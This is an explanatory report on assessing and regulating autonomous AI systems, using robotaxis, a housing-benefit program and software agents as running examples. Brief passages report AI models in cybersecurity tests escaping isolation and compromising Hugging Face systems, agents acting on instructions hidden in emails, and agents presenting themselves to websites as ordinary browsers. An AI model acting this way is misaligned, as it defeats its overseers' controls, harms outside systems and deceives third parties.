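# Assessing the impact of deployed autonomous AI systems, managing it, and making the duties legally binding

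## What counts as an autonomous system, an impact and a responsible party

An autonomous AI system selects and carries out actions or decisions without a person approving each one. Examples include driverless taxis, programs that rule on welfare claims, and software agents that work on other computers. Since nobody checks each action before it takes effect, protection must come from studying the likely effects before release, monitoring the real effects afterwards, and passing laws that require the people behind the system to do both.

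A robotaxi company puts several hundred driverless cars on the streets of one city. Passengers summon a car by phone, and staff in a remote centre send guidance to any car that gets stuck. Most of the people the cars could hurt, such as cyclists and pedestrians, never agreed to take part.

A city buys a program that decides claims for housing support. The program compares each application with tax and employment records, then grants, refuses or stops the payment, and the claimant gets a letter. A wrong refusal can make someone lose their home, and a mistake in one rule affects every similar claim.

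A firm may give a software agent built on a large language model the passwords to the firm's email, files and servers, and set it tasks that last for hours. The agent acts through tools, which are functions for running code, sending messages or changing records. Its actions can affect other people's computers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which models undergoing internal cybersecurity tests got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

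### Degrees of autonomy

Autonomy is a matter of degree. The EU AI Act, the European Union's main statute on AI, covers machine-based systems that operate "with varying levels of autonomy". *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) examines this definition. Engineers were grading automation long before the Act. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for the remote control of undersea vehicles.

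The best-known scale today is for road vehicles. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from the engineering association SAE International, defines six levels. The levels differ in who steers and sets the speed, who watches the road and reacts, who takes over when something fails, and whether the system works only under stated conditions. Those conditions (places, weather, speeds, types of road) make up the system's operational design domain.

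| Level | Steering and speed | Watching and reacting | Taking over after a failure | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1, driver assistance | Driver and system | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2, partial | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3, conditional | System | System | A person who stays ready to drive | Limited |
| 4, high | System | System | System | Limited |
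| 5, full | System | System | System | Wherever a typical driver could manage |

Vehicles count as autonomous from Level 3 upward, because a driver supervises throughout at Level 2 and below. A robotaxi that serves one city is at Level 4. If a sensor fails, or fog takes the car outside its operational design domain, the car has to bring itself to a "minimal risk condition", for instance by pulling onto the shoulder and stopping. It has to do this without relying on the passenger, who may be asleep.

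A higher level of driving automation does not mean a better or more advanced machine. Driverless airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have met Level 4 for decades, as SAE International points out. A Level 3 car on open roads in bad weather faces a much harder technical problem. The manufacturer assigns the level according to what the system is meant to do, and SAE International holds that no set of tests could settle it conclusively. Under the scale, a person who falls asleep in a Level 3 car still counts as the one on call to drive. A regulator can therefore use the level to identify who is supposed to be driving, but needs separate evidence of how well the driving goes.

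Software agents have no scale of comparable standing, or even an agreed definition. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, note that people use "agent" for a system that calls a tool, one that pursues a goal over many steps and one that adapts over time. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, avoid the dispute by asking what the user still has to do. Their example is a user who wants a report on how generative AI has affected the US economy.

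- At level 1 the user is an "operator", who plans the research and does most of it, while the agent suggests search terms or summarises a page on request. (This is an operator in the sense of someone working a machine, not of an organisation running a service.)
- At level 2 the user is a "collaborator". The two divide the tasks, and the user can take over the agent's share at any moment.
- At level 3 the user is a "consultant". The agent plans and does the work and asks for preferences along the way, and the user may have no means of taking over directly.
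- At level 4 the user is an "approver", whom the agent contacts only when it is blocked or about to do something consequential.
- At level 5 the user is an "observer", who can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch.

The model and its tools are the same at every level. Feng and colleagues conclude that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability, since even a very capable agent can be required to ask before every step and a weak one can be allowed to run unattended. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) placed 30 widely used agents on this scale. Chat assistants were mostly at levels 1 to 3 and browser agents at 4 to 5. Agents for business processes were at level 1 or 2 while a customer was setting them up, then often ran at 3 to 5, triggered by an incoming email or a changed database entry with no human involved. Because a single product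 can span most of the range, it makes more sense to assign a level to a particular use than to a product.

Neither scale was designed for benefit decisions, but the question about the user still applies. If a caseworker has to sign every refusal, the program formally only advises. Feng and colleagues worry about approvers who lose interest and rubber-stamp decisions, and a caseworker who handles hundreds of files a day and sees no reasons on the screen is probably in that position. To judge whether such a system is autonomous, an assessor should look at what staff do with its output, not only at the procedure manual.

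### What changes on deployment

Before release, developers mostly test what a system can do, but its effects on people once it is in use depend on where it runs, who deals with it, what it is allowed to access or change and how often it acts. Gardhouse and colleagues recount an example. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had an agent run a vending machine in its own offices, and after a poor first attempt an improved version did substantially better. At the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal*, the same system then lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish, problems that a test in Anthropic's offices alone would have missed.

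*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) compares what an agent can do with how people use it. It cites an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator, that Claude Opus 4.5 had an even chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours. In Anthropic's coding agent, the median stretch of uninterrupted work lasted about 45 seconds, and only one stretch in a thousand ran beyond roughly 42 minutes. Anthropic notes that the two measures are not directly comparable, because METR's hours are human working time and the minutes are the agent's running time. Users' permission settings are perhaps more informative. New users let the agent act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The product's autonomy in use therefore depends on its users' habits, and a developer cannot determine it by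 testing before release.

Anthropic also judged that 0.8% of the actions customers' agents took through its models were irreversible. The share is small, but it amounts to about 8,000 actions in a sample of nearly a million. The classification was rough because Claude did the sorting and privacy limits kept the researchers from inspecting the underlying records.

### Hazard, risk, impact and harm

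A **hazard** is a thing or situation that could hurt someone, such as a robotaxi that loses a sensor at night and stops in a live traffic lane. **Risk** combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one such stop in 1,000 ends in a collision and one in 20 of those collisions injures someone. A fleet that makes 2,000 such stops a year would then average two collisions a year and one injury every ten years. *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues, 2026) likewise divides risk assessment into identifying hazards and then analysing their likelihood and severity.

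**Impact** is broader and covers every change the fleet makes to people's lives and surroundings, compared with a baseline of what would have happened without it. The stopped car holding up a bus is an impact. If the fleet also keeps drunk drivers off the road, that is a good impact. **Harm** is the damage someone actually suffers, such as whiplash to a driver who runs into the stopped car. A hazard can exist for years without harming anybody, and a system with a low risk per trip can still do a lot of harm if it makes enough trips. The stop also shows that a response chosen to minimise risk can create a hazard for drivers behind.

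Impacts fall on individuals, groups and surroundings. ISO/IEC 42005, the international guidance on AI impact assessment, uses almost the same division, into individuals, groups and society at large (ISO, 2025). Effects on individuals are the easiest to see because they happen to an identifiable person, such as a cyclist with a broken arm or a tenant left without a payment.

Effects on groups show up only when someone counts the outcomes for each group. Suppose the housing program wrongly refuses 2% of valid claims overall. The rate could be 1% for the four-fifths of claimants with a steady salary and 6% for the fifth with irregular earnings. Neither a single refusal letter nor the average would reveal this difference. What a service leaves out can also affect groups differently. A robotaxi fleet, for example, might give blind passengers new freedom but be useless to anyone in a wheelchair.

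Effects on surroundings reach people who never deal with the system, so an assessor who interviews only customers will miss them. Cars that hesitate at junctions delay other traffic, sometimes including fire engines. Wrong refusals add to the work of appeal tribunals and advice charities. Software agents affect other people's websites and servers, whose owners often cannot tell what is visiting them. For 21 of the 30 agents they studied, Staufer and colleagues found no documented practice of disclosing by default that an AI was acting, and six agents presented themselves to websites as ordinary browsers.

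### Manufacturer, operator and owner

The **manufacturer** develops the system and puts it on the market. The EU AI Act uses the word "provider", and some US laws use "developer". The **operator** runs the system in practice. The EU AI Act and several US laws use the word "deployer". The **owner** holds title to the system.

A robotaxi company with its own fleet fills all three roles. It wrote the driving software, decides where and when the cars go, and owns them. This makes it easy to identify who is responsible. The company has the test results and crash data, and it can change the software or recall every car. However, no other party to the arrangement has a reason to question the company's account. Even here, the owner can be a separate party, for example if a finance company holds title to the cars and leases them out. That owner knows little about the software and has no control over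 the driving, but it may still be held liable, because some laws impose strict liability (liability without proof of carelessness) on whoever owns or keeps a vehicle.

When a city acquires a benefit-decision system, the vendor is the manufacturer and the city's housing department is the operator. The vendor knows how the program was built and how it did in tests, but it may never see an appeal. The department knows the claimants, sets the rules for stopping a payment and sends the letters, but it may have no right to inspect the model. Ownership depends on the contract, and cities often license software instead of buying it outright, which leaves title with the vendor.

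With software agents, the work can be divided further, among the developer of the underlying model, the firm that builds an agent product on it and the business that sets the product up for its own use. Staufer and colleagues describe this division for Breeze, a tool that customers of the software company HubSpot use to build their own agents. HubSpot cannot foresee every setting in which the agents will run, and the customer cannot examine the model. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the EU AI Act assumes clearly separated roles and that this assumption fits agents poorly. The objection seems right, but the three roles are still useful because one can ask, for each duty, who has the information to carry it out and who has the power to change the system. Where those are two different firms, the contract or the law has to require the firm with the information to share it with the other.

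### Where impact assessment comes from

An impact assessment is a documented study of how a system affects people, groups and surroundings, made before release and updated in use. The idea is older than AI. Under the National Environmental Policy Act, which the US Congress passed in 1969, a federal agency that plans a major project, such as a dam or a highway, must first publish a detailed statement of the project's environmental effects and of the alternatives. The agency does not have to choose the least harmful option. The US Supreme Court confirmed in 1989 that the Act allows an unwise decision as long as it is an informed one, and critics have complained about this weakness in impact assessments ever since.

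Article 35 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, has applied since May 2018. It shifted impact assessment from the environment to people's rights and freedoms, and it bound private companies as well as public bodies. Before starting, anyone whose use of personal data is likely to create a high risk must describe the processing, justify why it is necessary, assess the risks and set out measures to address them. The article explicitly covers automated decisions with legal effects, such as the refusal of a benefit. But it applies only to the use of personal data, so it fits the housing program much better than the case of a car stopped in a traffic lane.

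Also in 2018, the AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, proposed algorithmic impact assessments for public agencies. These would assess the decision system itself, whatever data it used. Agencies would also tell the public which systems they had, let independent researchers examine them and give affected people a way to challenge the results. Canada made part of this mandatory in 2019. According to Irigoyen and colleagues, federal projects that automate decisions about people must complete a questionnaire that scores them from Level I to Level IV, and a higher score brings heavier duties, up to outside peer review. ISO's 2025 guidance recommends repeating the assessment from design through to monitoring after release. Repeating it matters more for an autonomous system than for a dam, because a software update can quickly change how the system behaves.

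Before an autonomous system is released, its manufacturer and operator estimate its effects and show that it is safe enough to start operating. Once it is running, they measure its actual effects against the baseline, reduce the harm they find, and report serious incidents to an authority. Legislators and courts bind them to these steps through statutes, contracts and liability, and regulators enforce these duties. In practice, the steps repeat. If a robotaxi blocks an ambulance in a way nobody foresaw, the company revises its estimate, and the legislature may revise its statute.

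## Estimating effects on people before release

Two international documents set out how to predict an AI system's effects on people before it is released. ISO/IEC's *AI system impact assessment* (2025), published as ISO/IEC 42005, covers how an organisation should run the assessment and what it should record. The *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, divides the work into four elements: a study of the system's context, consultation, a rating of risks and impacts, and a plan to reduce them. Both are voluntary, and a city that wants to automate its housing-support decisions, for example, could follow either.

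Under the ISO/IEC guidance, the organisation decides before the assessment begins who is responsible, which uses count as sensitive and what scale it will use for impacts. Fixing the scale early makes sense because a team that chooses it after seeing the effects can choose one that makes them look small.

### Describing the system and its misuse

A description of a system should be specific enough for a reader to find the system's weak points. Suppose the housing department writes that every night its program compares each open claim with the latest monthly tax file, stops the next payment if recorded income exceeds declared income by more than 10%, and posts a letter the following day. A reader can see that a claimant who earns little in March and a lot in April may cross the 10% line without having lied, and that the payment stops before the letter arrives. A reader could find neither problem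 if the department wrote only that the program "supports caseworkers in checking eligibility".

ISO/IEC 42005 has headings for the system's functions, purpose and intended uses, its data and their quality, its algorithms and models, and the places and languages of use. For a software agent, the description also needs to list every tool and password the agent will have. Customers can often loosen an agent's permissions, and Anthropic found that experienced users let agents run unsupervised more often than new users do. The assessor should therefore assume the loosest setting that customers can choose.

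The standard has separate headings for unintended uses, failures and foreseeable misuse. The department's managers might lower the 10% line to meet a savings target, or pass the program's output to fraud investigators, who would treat a mismatch as evidence of dishonesty. A former partner might report false income. Someone on the street can trap a robotaxi passenger by standing in front of the car. An outsider can email hidden instructions to a software agent, which may carry them out using its owner's passwords. None of these people needs special skill, so a manufacturer can hardly call their behaviour unforeseeable.

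At this stage the Council of Europe recommends "zero questions", which concern whether anyone should build or use the system at all. Would an existing process solve the problem better? Are the data good enough? Would the effects be fair across groups? Does the organisation have the staff and money to deal with the risks? If the answers show that the system is incompatible with human rights, the project ends there. The remaining steps are also unnecessary if the system is unlikely to affect anybody's rights, so the method doesn't burden trivial projects.

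### Whom the system affects, and compared with what

ISO/IEC 42005 separates the people whom a system affects directly from other interested parties. In the housing case, the people directly affected include the claimant and the claimant's partner and children, who would lose the same home. Landlords, caseworkers, appeal tribunals and advice charities are other interested parties. The assessor should also consider eligible people who never apply because they have heard that the program stops payments without warning. They will not appear in any of the department's data.

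How many people a system affects and for how long matter as well as who they are. The Council of Europe's examples range from a chatbot at a charity with 60 employees to a digital identity platform that controls access to social protection for over 50 million people. It also uses "exposure" for the share of a group that a system harms, and notes that people on low incomes may be highly exposed to a model that allocates public benefits. As for duration, a wrong refusal that the department corrects after two months may already have led to rent arrears, and a record of arrears can count against a tenant for years.

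The effects then have to be compared with a baseline, and the obvious one is current practice. Suppose caseworkers now wrongly refuse 3% of valid claims, and tests predict that the program would wrongly refuse 2% overall but 6% of those from people with irregular earnings, as in the earlier invented example. In a year with 10,000 valid claims, the comparison looks like this.

| Claimants | Valid claims | Wrongly refused by caseworkers | Wrongly refused by the program | Change |
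|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady salary | 8,000 | 220 | 80 | −140 |
| Irregular earnings | 2,000 | 80 | 120 | +40 |
| All | 10,000 | 300 | 200 | −100 |

The program makes 200 wrong refusals, a hundred fewer than the baseline, but it makes 40 more in the group that was already worse off. An assessor needs both the baseline and the breakdown by group, and might otherwise reject a system that helps most people or approve it without learning about the extra 40.

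An assessment that uses only the present system as its baseline would leave out other options. The city could train its caseworkers better, or let the program grant claims automatically and send every proposed refusal to a person. In this example the second option would keep much of the time saving and avoid most of the harm, provided that the caseworkers really looked at the files. The baseline is harder to state for a robotaxi, since some passengers would otherwise have taken a taxi or a bus, and a few would have driven drunk.

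### Consulting the people affected

Claimants and caseworkers often know things that a project team does not. A caseworker might know that the tax file arrives late every April. A claimant who works as a cleaner for three employers might know that her income appears twice whenever one of them corrects a payslip. Either fact would change the forecast, and the vendor's documentation is unlikely to include it.

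The Council of Europe divides consultation into five steps. First, the team identifies who has a stake in the system and who has the least influence over it. Second, it considers its members' education, income and working lives, and the viewpoints they lack. Third, it decides what it wants from the consultation. Fourth, it chooses a method that suits the people concerned. Finally, it carries out the consultation and documents it.

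In the housing project, the second step might show that every member of the team has a permanent contract and a monthly salary, and that none of them has had to declare an irregular income. The team could then ask an advice charity to recruit a dozen claimants who have, pay them for an evening, provide interpreters, and give them the draft refusal letter. If half of them cannot find the deadline for an appeal, the city has found a serious fault before refusing any claims. The city would also need to test the program on past claims, because a meeting with twelve people cannot show how often it will be wrong.

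Some groups are hard to reach. People who have already lost their homes may have no address to which an invitation can be sent. A software agent may affect the owners of thousands of websites whom its manufacturer can't identify in advance, so the manufacturer would have to consult people in a similar position, such as the administrators of a few typical servers. The people affected by robotaxis are easier to identify, and the consultation should include firefighters, bus drivers, cyclists and wheelchair users as well as passengers.

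Consultation is useful, but rules protect it less than any other step. The Council of Europe leaves it to the project team's discretion. Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires certain operators to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) but not to consult anyone. *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025), from the Spanish consumer federation CECU, criticises this gap, the article's limited scope and its thin procedural safeguards. The legal scholar Alessandro Mantelero, whose work is discussed below, also finds the duty to involve people weak. Canada's scoring rules give only a little credit for consultation.

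### Rating by points: the Canadian questionnaire

For federal projects, Canada requires a questionnaire that turns the whole assessment into a score. The version in force in May 2026, described in the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, has 65 questions about risks and 41 about measures to reduce them, and each answer carries points. The tool is open source, so the city could use it too. The last column below shows one result that the housing program might get.

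| Area | Questions | Maximum points | Housing program (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 12 |
| System | 9 | 17 | 9 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 9 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 33 |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 31 |
| **Raw impact score** | **65** | **169** | **95** |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| De-risking and mitigation | 37 | 67 | 56 |
| **Mitigation score** | **41** | **77** | **62** |

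The impact level depends on the score as a percentage of the maximum, 169. Level I, little or no impact, runs up to 25%. Level II, moderate impact, covers 26% to 50%. Level III, high impact, covers 51% to 75%, and Level IV covers anything higher. The housing program's raw score of 95 is 56% of the maximum, so it is Level III.

The mitigation score can lower this result. If a project earns at least 80% of the 77 mitigation points, which means 62 or more, the tool deducts 15% of the raw score. The housing program has exactly 62, so its score falls by 14.25 points to 80.75, or 48% of 169, which puts it in Level II. With 61 mitigation points, it would stay at 56% and Level III.

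The duties that depend on the level include human involvement in decisions. Under the directive behind the questionnaire, a person must make the final decision at Level III, whereas the program may decide alone at Level II. A single mitigation point can therefore determine whether the system is allowed to be autonomous.

The deduction changes a project's level only when its raw score is near a boundary between levels. A raw score of 110 is 65%, and the deduction reduces it to 55%, which is still Level III. The deduction is also all or nothing, so a project with 61 mitigation points gets no deduction, the same as a project with none. Consultation accounts for only 10 of the 77 points, so a department that consulted nobody could still reach 67 points, or 87%, and get the full deduction.

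A published assessment shows how departments fill in the form. Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* concerns a model for employment insurance. The department has to recalculate a claim when new information comes in, and about 300,000 such cases arise each year. The model predicts whether a recalculation would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged, so that the department can close the "no change" cases and give officers the rest. The project got 30 risk points and 29 mitigation points, and the tool placed it at Level I. At that level the department needs no peer review and does not have to notify claimants. (It used an older version of the tool, which according to Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* had around 80 questions and took at least 35 minutes, so the points do not convert with the table above.)

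Eighteen of the 30 risk points came from questions about data, such as whether the system draws on several sources. The predicted effects on people's rights, dignity, health and finances added one point each, because the department rated each effect "little to no impact". The department said its clients were not particularly vulnerable, and it consulted no one outside the federal government.

The department gave weak reasons for its answers. It wrote that the effects on rights would be small because the model would reduce a backlog and ease officers' workload. It repeated this explanation word for word for dignity and privacy and for how long the effects would last. Its explanation of the financial effects was more informative, stating that the model identifies "no change" cases correctly 90% of the time and that at worst someone entitled to more money gets nothing extra. If the 90% figure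 means that one closure in ten is wrong, 100,000 closures would leave 10,000 people on the wrong rate. Officers check a random sample and recalculate any claim if the claimant asks, but claimants who have heard nothing have no reason to ask.

The department also classed the model as partial automation that supports an officer. But no officer reviews the cases the model closes unless a spot check or an inquiry prompts it, so that part of the system is autonomous by the definition used here.

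### Rating each right separately

Mantelero (2026) rejects the idea of a total in *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI*, a note for the European Commission's research department. Its readers are scientists seeking EU funding and the experts who review the ethics of their projects. The note carries the warning that it "does not constitute official EU guidance", but it is of wider interest because its method follows the AI Act's duties and Mantelero also shaped the Catalan data protection authority's assessment model.

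The assessor rates the risk to each right separately as low, medium, high or very high. *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) summarises the four considerations: the probability of harm, the number of people exposed to it, its gravity and the difficulty of putting it right. The first two determine the likelihood of harm, and the last two determine its severity. A final table combines likelihood and severity into an overall level for that right. The assessor never converts the levels into numbers or averages them across rights.

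For the housing program, the result might look like this. The ratings are invented, and the last column follows a rule that very high severity always means an overall rating of at least "high".

| Right | Probability | Exposure | Gravity | Effort to repair | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Housing assistance | Low | Low | Very high | Very high | High |
| Non-discrimination | High | Medium | High | High | High |
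| Effective remedy | Very high | Very high | High | Medium | Very high |
| Personal data | Medium | Very high | Low | Low | Medium |

Few claimants would lose their homes because of a mistake, but those who did might never recover the tenancy. The rating for non-discrimination reflects the higher error rate among people with irregular earnings, who are a fifth of all claimants. The right to an effective remedy has the worst rating because the draft letter in this example doesn't identify the record or rule that led to the refusal, so everyone refused will struggle to challenge the decision. The program reads all claimants' tax records, but the department was already entitled to do so, and the added intrusion is small.

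Mantelero (2024) explains the ban on averaging in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*. Each right protects something different, and a low risk to one does not make up for a high risk to another. If the city numbered the levels from 1 to 4, the four overall ratings would average 3, or "high". It could then lower the average by tightening access to the tax records, while claimants still received letters they could not contest. With separate ratings, the department can see that it must rewrite the letter to give reasons. It then rates that right again.

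Assessing each right separately also guards against the common shortcut of using the data protection assessment that the GDPR already requires to cover every other right. According to the passages that Rijo quotes from the 2026 note, such assessments in practice cover other rights only to a limited extent, and they justify the final decision in data protection terms even when the main issue is something else. In the housing program, for example, the use of personal data is the least serious problem.

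*Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) adapts the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's risk model, which considers hazard, exposure, vulnerability and response, and then applies a legal balancing test. Vulnerability and response are useful additions for assessing benefit decisions. A family with three months' savings can survive a wrong refusal that would leave another family homeless, and a hardship fund that pays within two days changes the outcome for both. Mantelero's method can include these facts under gravity and effort, but an assessor has to remember to look for them.

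### Recording the result

The EU AI Act prescribes the content of the record for the operators it covers. Article 27(1), reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27*, has six elements. For the housing department they would come to something like this:

- **The process in which the operator will use the system.** The department describes the nightly comparison, the 10% line and what happens to a claim afterwards.
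- **The period and frequency of use.** The program runs every night, for a contract term of four years.
- **The categories of people and groups it is likely to affect.** These include claimants and their households, with irregular earners listed separately.
- **The specific risks of harm to them.** Here the department draws on what the manufacturer has disclosed about errors and limits, and adds what it knows about its own claimants.
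- **Human oversight.** The record names the staff who can reverse a decision and says how quickly they can do it.
- **Measures for when a risk materialises.** The department sets out who takes charge, how claimants complain and how it restores a payment.

The six elements listed in Article 27(1) do not include a baseline, benefits or consultation, so an operator who supplies only those six may comply with the law and still have a poor basis for deciding whether to go ahead. ISO/IEC 42005 has the organisation document benefits as well as harms, and includes a step for approving the assessment. Someone with the power to stop the project should give that approval.

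An operator may rely on an earlier assessment in similar cases, including one by the manufacturer, but must update the information when it changes. Reuse saves work, but a manufacturer's assessment for one city can miss what matters in another. Assessors in a city where most tenants have salaried jobs, for example, would find little wrong with the 10% line.

The Catalan Data Protection Authority (APDCAT) has turned Mantelero's method into a practical tool. The authority's *Global Awards Entry Form 2025* (2025) lists the tool's parts as a methodology, a template and four use cases. Mantelero, Guzmán and colleagues (2025), who wrote *Model FRIA (Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment)*, the Croatian edition of the guide, came from universities, a bank and a town council, so they included people who would have to use it. All four use cases are real, and one came from social welfare services. Mantelero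 told APDCAT in an interview that the hardest part was keeping the model simple, because most other models have too many variables and questions.

The version that combines data protection and fundamental rights has been harder to keep simple. The *DPIA-FRIA Model Template* from DPD en Xarxa, the network of Catalan data protection officers, is 64 pages long. The rights assessment takes up only the last five, which contain a planning questionnaire and the rating tables. An early question is whether the organisation could get the same results by less intrusive means, which is a good question for any project. APDCAT is also designing software to identify risks and measures automatically. This would save time, but it might encourage departments to accept whatever the software suggests.

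On 16 November 2026 the European Commission published a draft of a standard EU form for assessing an AI system's impact on fundamental rights, described in *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*. The Commission's AI Office wrote the draft with input from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights. The form's questions follow the six elements of Article 27(1), and an explanatory notice covers such matters as who has to do the assessment and how it relates to the manufacturer's duties. The public can comment until 15 January 2027, and the Office is also looking for operators to try the form on their own systems. Once the form is final, operators will have to use it and send the completed version to the authority that supervises the market. The duty to assess applies from 2 December 2027.

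A common form makes assessments easier to compare and harder to leave incomplete. But *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* (2025), by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) and the Danish Institute for Human Rights, warns that operators will treat the assessment as a checklist. The employment insurance case suggests that the warning is sound, since every box on that form had an answer but several of the answers explained nothing.

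### How far to trust the ratings

Canada's method is easier to criticize than Mantelero's because its arithmetic is public. A single point can move a project across a boundary, as with the housing program's 62nd mitigation point. Defenders can reply that any rule that ties duties to levels must draw a line somewhere, and that a fixed line at least treats departments alike. Mantelero's method also has boundaries, and it is harder to check whether a rating should be "high" or "very high" than whether a score should be 61 or 62.

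This reply does not justify the deduction. Mantelero objected in 2024 that no evidence supports either the 80% threshold or the 15% reduction. The sudden jump is also easy to avoid. If the deduction grew in proportion to the mitigation score, from nothing up to 15%, one extra mitigation point would lower the housing program's result by about a tenth of a percentage point. The boundaries between levels would remain, but a department would gain less from finding one more point.

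Unknown answers are a worse problem, because the Government of Canada instructs departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know the answer. This is cautious for mitigation questions, where a department gets no credit for a safeguard it cannot confirm, but it can make the score too low on risk questions. A project with 84 points and one unanswered risk question worth up to four would stay just under 50%, at Level II. If the true answer is the worst one, the score should be 88, or 52%, which is Level III. A project may therefore get lighter duties because its risks were investigated less. An assessor can correct for this by calculating the score with both the best and the worst answer to each unknown question, and applying the stricter level until the answers are known.

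Both methods also rely on ordinal scales, in which the levels have an order but no fixed distance between them. Many risk tables multiply these levels as if they were quantities. Suppose one harm has probability level 2 and severity level 3, and another has probability level 1 and severity level 4. The products are 6 and 4, so the first harm looks worse. But the numbers are arbitrary labels that show only the order. If each step in severity means ten times as much damage, the severity levels should be 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. The products are then 200 and 1,000, so the second harm looks worse, although neither harm has changed.

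The Canadian tool adds its points instead of multiplying them, which raises a similar difficulty. In the employment insurance assessment, a link to other IT systems added four points, as many as the effects on rights, dignity, health and finances together. Across the current questionnaire, data can add up to 55 points and impact up to 52. These weights remain a judgment by the people who wrote the tool, and the department's answers cannot show whether complicated data are a good sign of trouble.

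Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, defend measurement against the view that rights cannot be quantified. Courts already rank interferences with rights by seriousness and sometimes award money for them, so interferences can be compared even where putting a price on them would be absurd. They accept that multiplying severity by probability can make a catastrophic but very unlikely harm look like a minor risk. They propose assessing severity first and estimating probability only for harms that are severe enough to matter. The housing table follows the same idea when it rates a rare loss of a home as "high".

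A probability rating without numbers can still be ambiguous because, as Gasiola and colleagues point out, probability depends on the event one has in mind. Suppose that one decision in 10,000 causes someone to lose their home. If the city makes 30,000 decisions a year, it should expect three such losses annually, and if the cases are independent, the chance of at least one is about 95%. The probability is therefore "low" for a single claimant but "very high" for the city over a year, so an assessor using Mantelero's method needs to say which event the rating describes. Too little data can also make an estimate misleading. If a pilot with 300 claims led to no lost homes, an assessor could report a probability of zero, although the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1%. Gasiola and colleagues recommend estimates under more than one interpretation, so the city should report both the rate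 per claimant and the expected number of losses per year.

Separate ratings can also be made to look lower by dividing one safety issue into several, each with a lower apparent risk. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* warns of this practice, which it calls "accident splitting". The housing department could do it by replacing "people with irregular earnings" with seasonal workers, the self-employed and people with several jobs. Each group would be small, and exposure might fall from medium to low in every row. The ministry adds that such tables do not show the overall risk, but it still finds them useful for identifying serious issues that need closer study. That seems the right use for Mantelero's table too. The Canadian total does give an overall figure, which an administration with hundreds of projects needs to decide where to send its reviewers.

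The strongest objection to all these methods is that the people who rate the project usually want it to go ahead. Gasiola and colleagues use the term "risk hacking" for choosing definitions and measurements that produce a lower classification. This can happen without lying, because a team that believes in its program will tend to judge harm unlikely and complaints easy to resolve.

Canada has several safeguards against this. The government advises departments to use a team with varied expertise and requires them to consult their lawyers before development begins. Departments complete the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes into production, and they may have to show evidence for their answers. Privacy officials review the assessment before the department publishes the final version. Publication lets readers find errors. In the employment insurance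 assessment, for example, the department said its system would interface with other IT systems, but later claimed a mitigation point because the information stayed in a closed system with no connections to any other. The contradiction was still there when the document went online, so the earlier reviewers had either missed it or let it pass.

The Council of Europe lets authorities or project teams choose between numbers, levels and plain rules for rating effects. The method probably matters less than who does the rating. A city could have a second group, with no stake in the project, rate the same evidence without seeing the first group's answers. If the two groups disagree about how many claimants would lose their homes, the city needs more evidence before it signs.

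## Showing before release that a system is safe enough

A housing department whose system gets a "high" rating may have to rewrite a letter. A robotaxi company needs more than ratings, because its car can kill a pedestrian in seconds and no appeal can undo that. Before the first trip without a driver, the company has to show how the car could hurt people, what prevents that, and how good the evidence is.

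### Rating hazards and setting safety goals

Carmakers usually start with ISO 26262, an international standard on faults in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems. Engineers list the ways in which each function could fail, pair each failure with a driving situation, and rate the pair on three scales:

- **Severity** runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (injuries that may well kill).
- **Exposure** runs from E0 to E4 and measures how often the car is in that situation, however rarely the part fails.
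- **Controllability** runs from C0 to C3, and C3 means that the people involved would find it difficult or impossible to avoid the harm.

Together the ratings determine a safety integrity level from A to D, with D requiring the most rigorous design and testing. The standard uses a lookup table, but adding the three numbers gives the same answer as long as none is zero: 10 is D, 9 is C, 8 is B and 7 is A. A lower total requires only ordinary quality control. The following example uses invented ratings for two robotaxi hazards.

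| Hazard | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The brakes do not respond as the car nears an occupied crossing | S3 | E4 | C3 | D |
| The car brakes to a halt for no reason on a fast road at night | S3 | E3 | C2 | B |

The team then writes a safety goal for each hazard. For the crossing, the goal could be that no single fault may prevent the car from stopping in time. Engineers turn the goal into requirements for particular parts, such as a second braking circuit with its own power supply.

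In an ordinary car, controllability depends mostly on the driver, who can pull the handbrake or steer away. A robotaxi has no driver, so only people outside the car can react. If it stops for no reason, drivers behind it can often brake, so that hazard is rated C2. If it fails to slow down for a pedestrian, the pedestrian has little chance of avoiding it.

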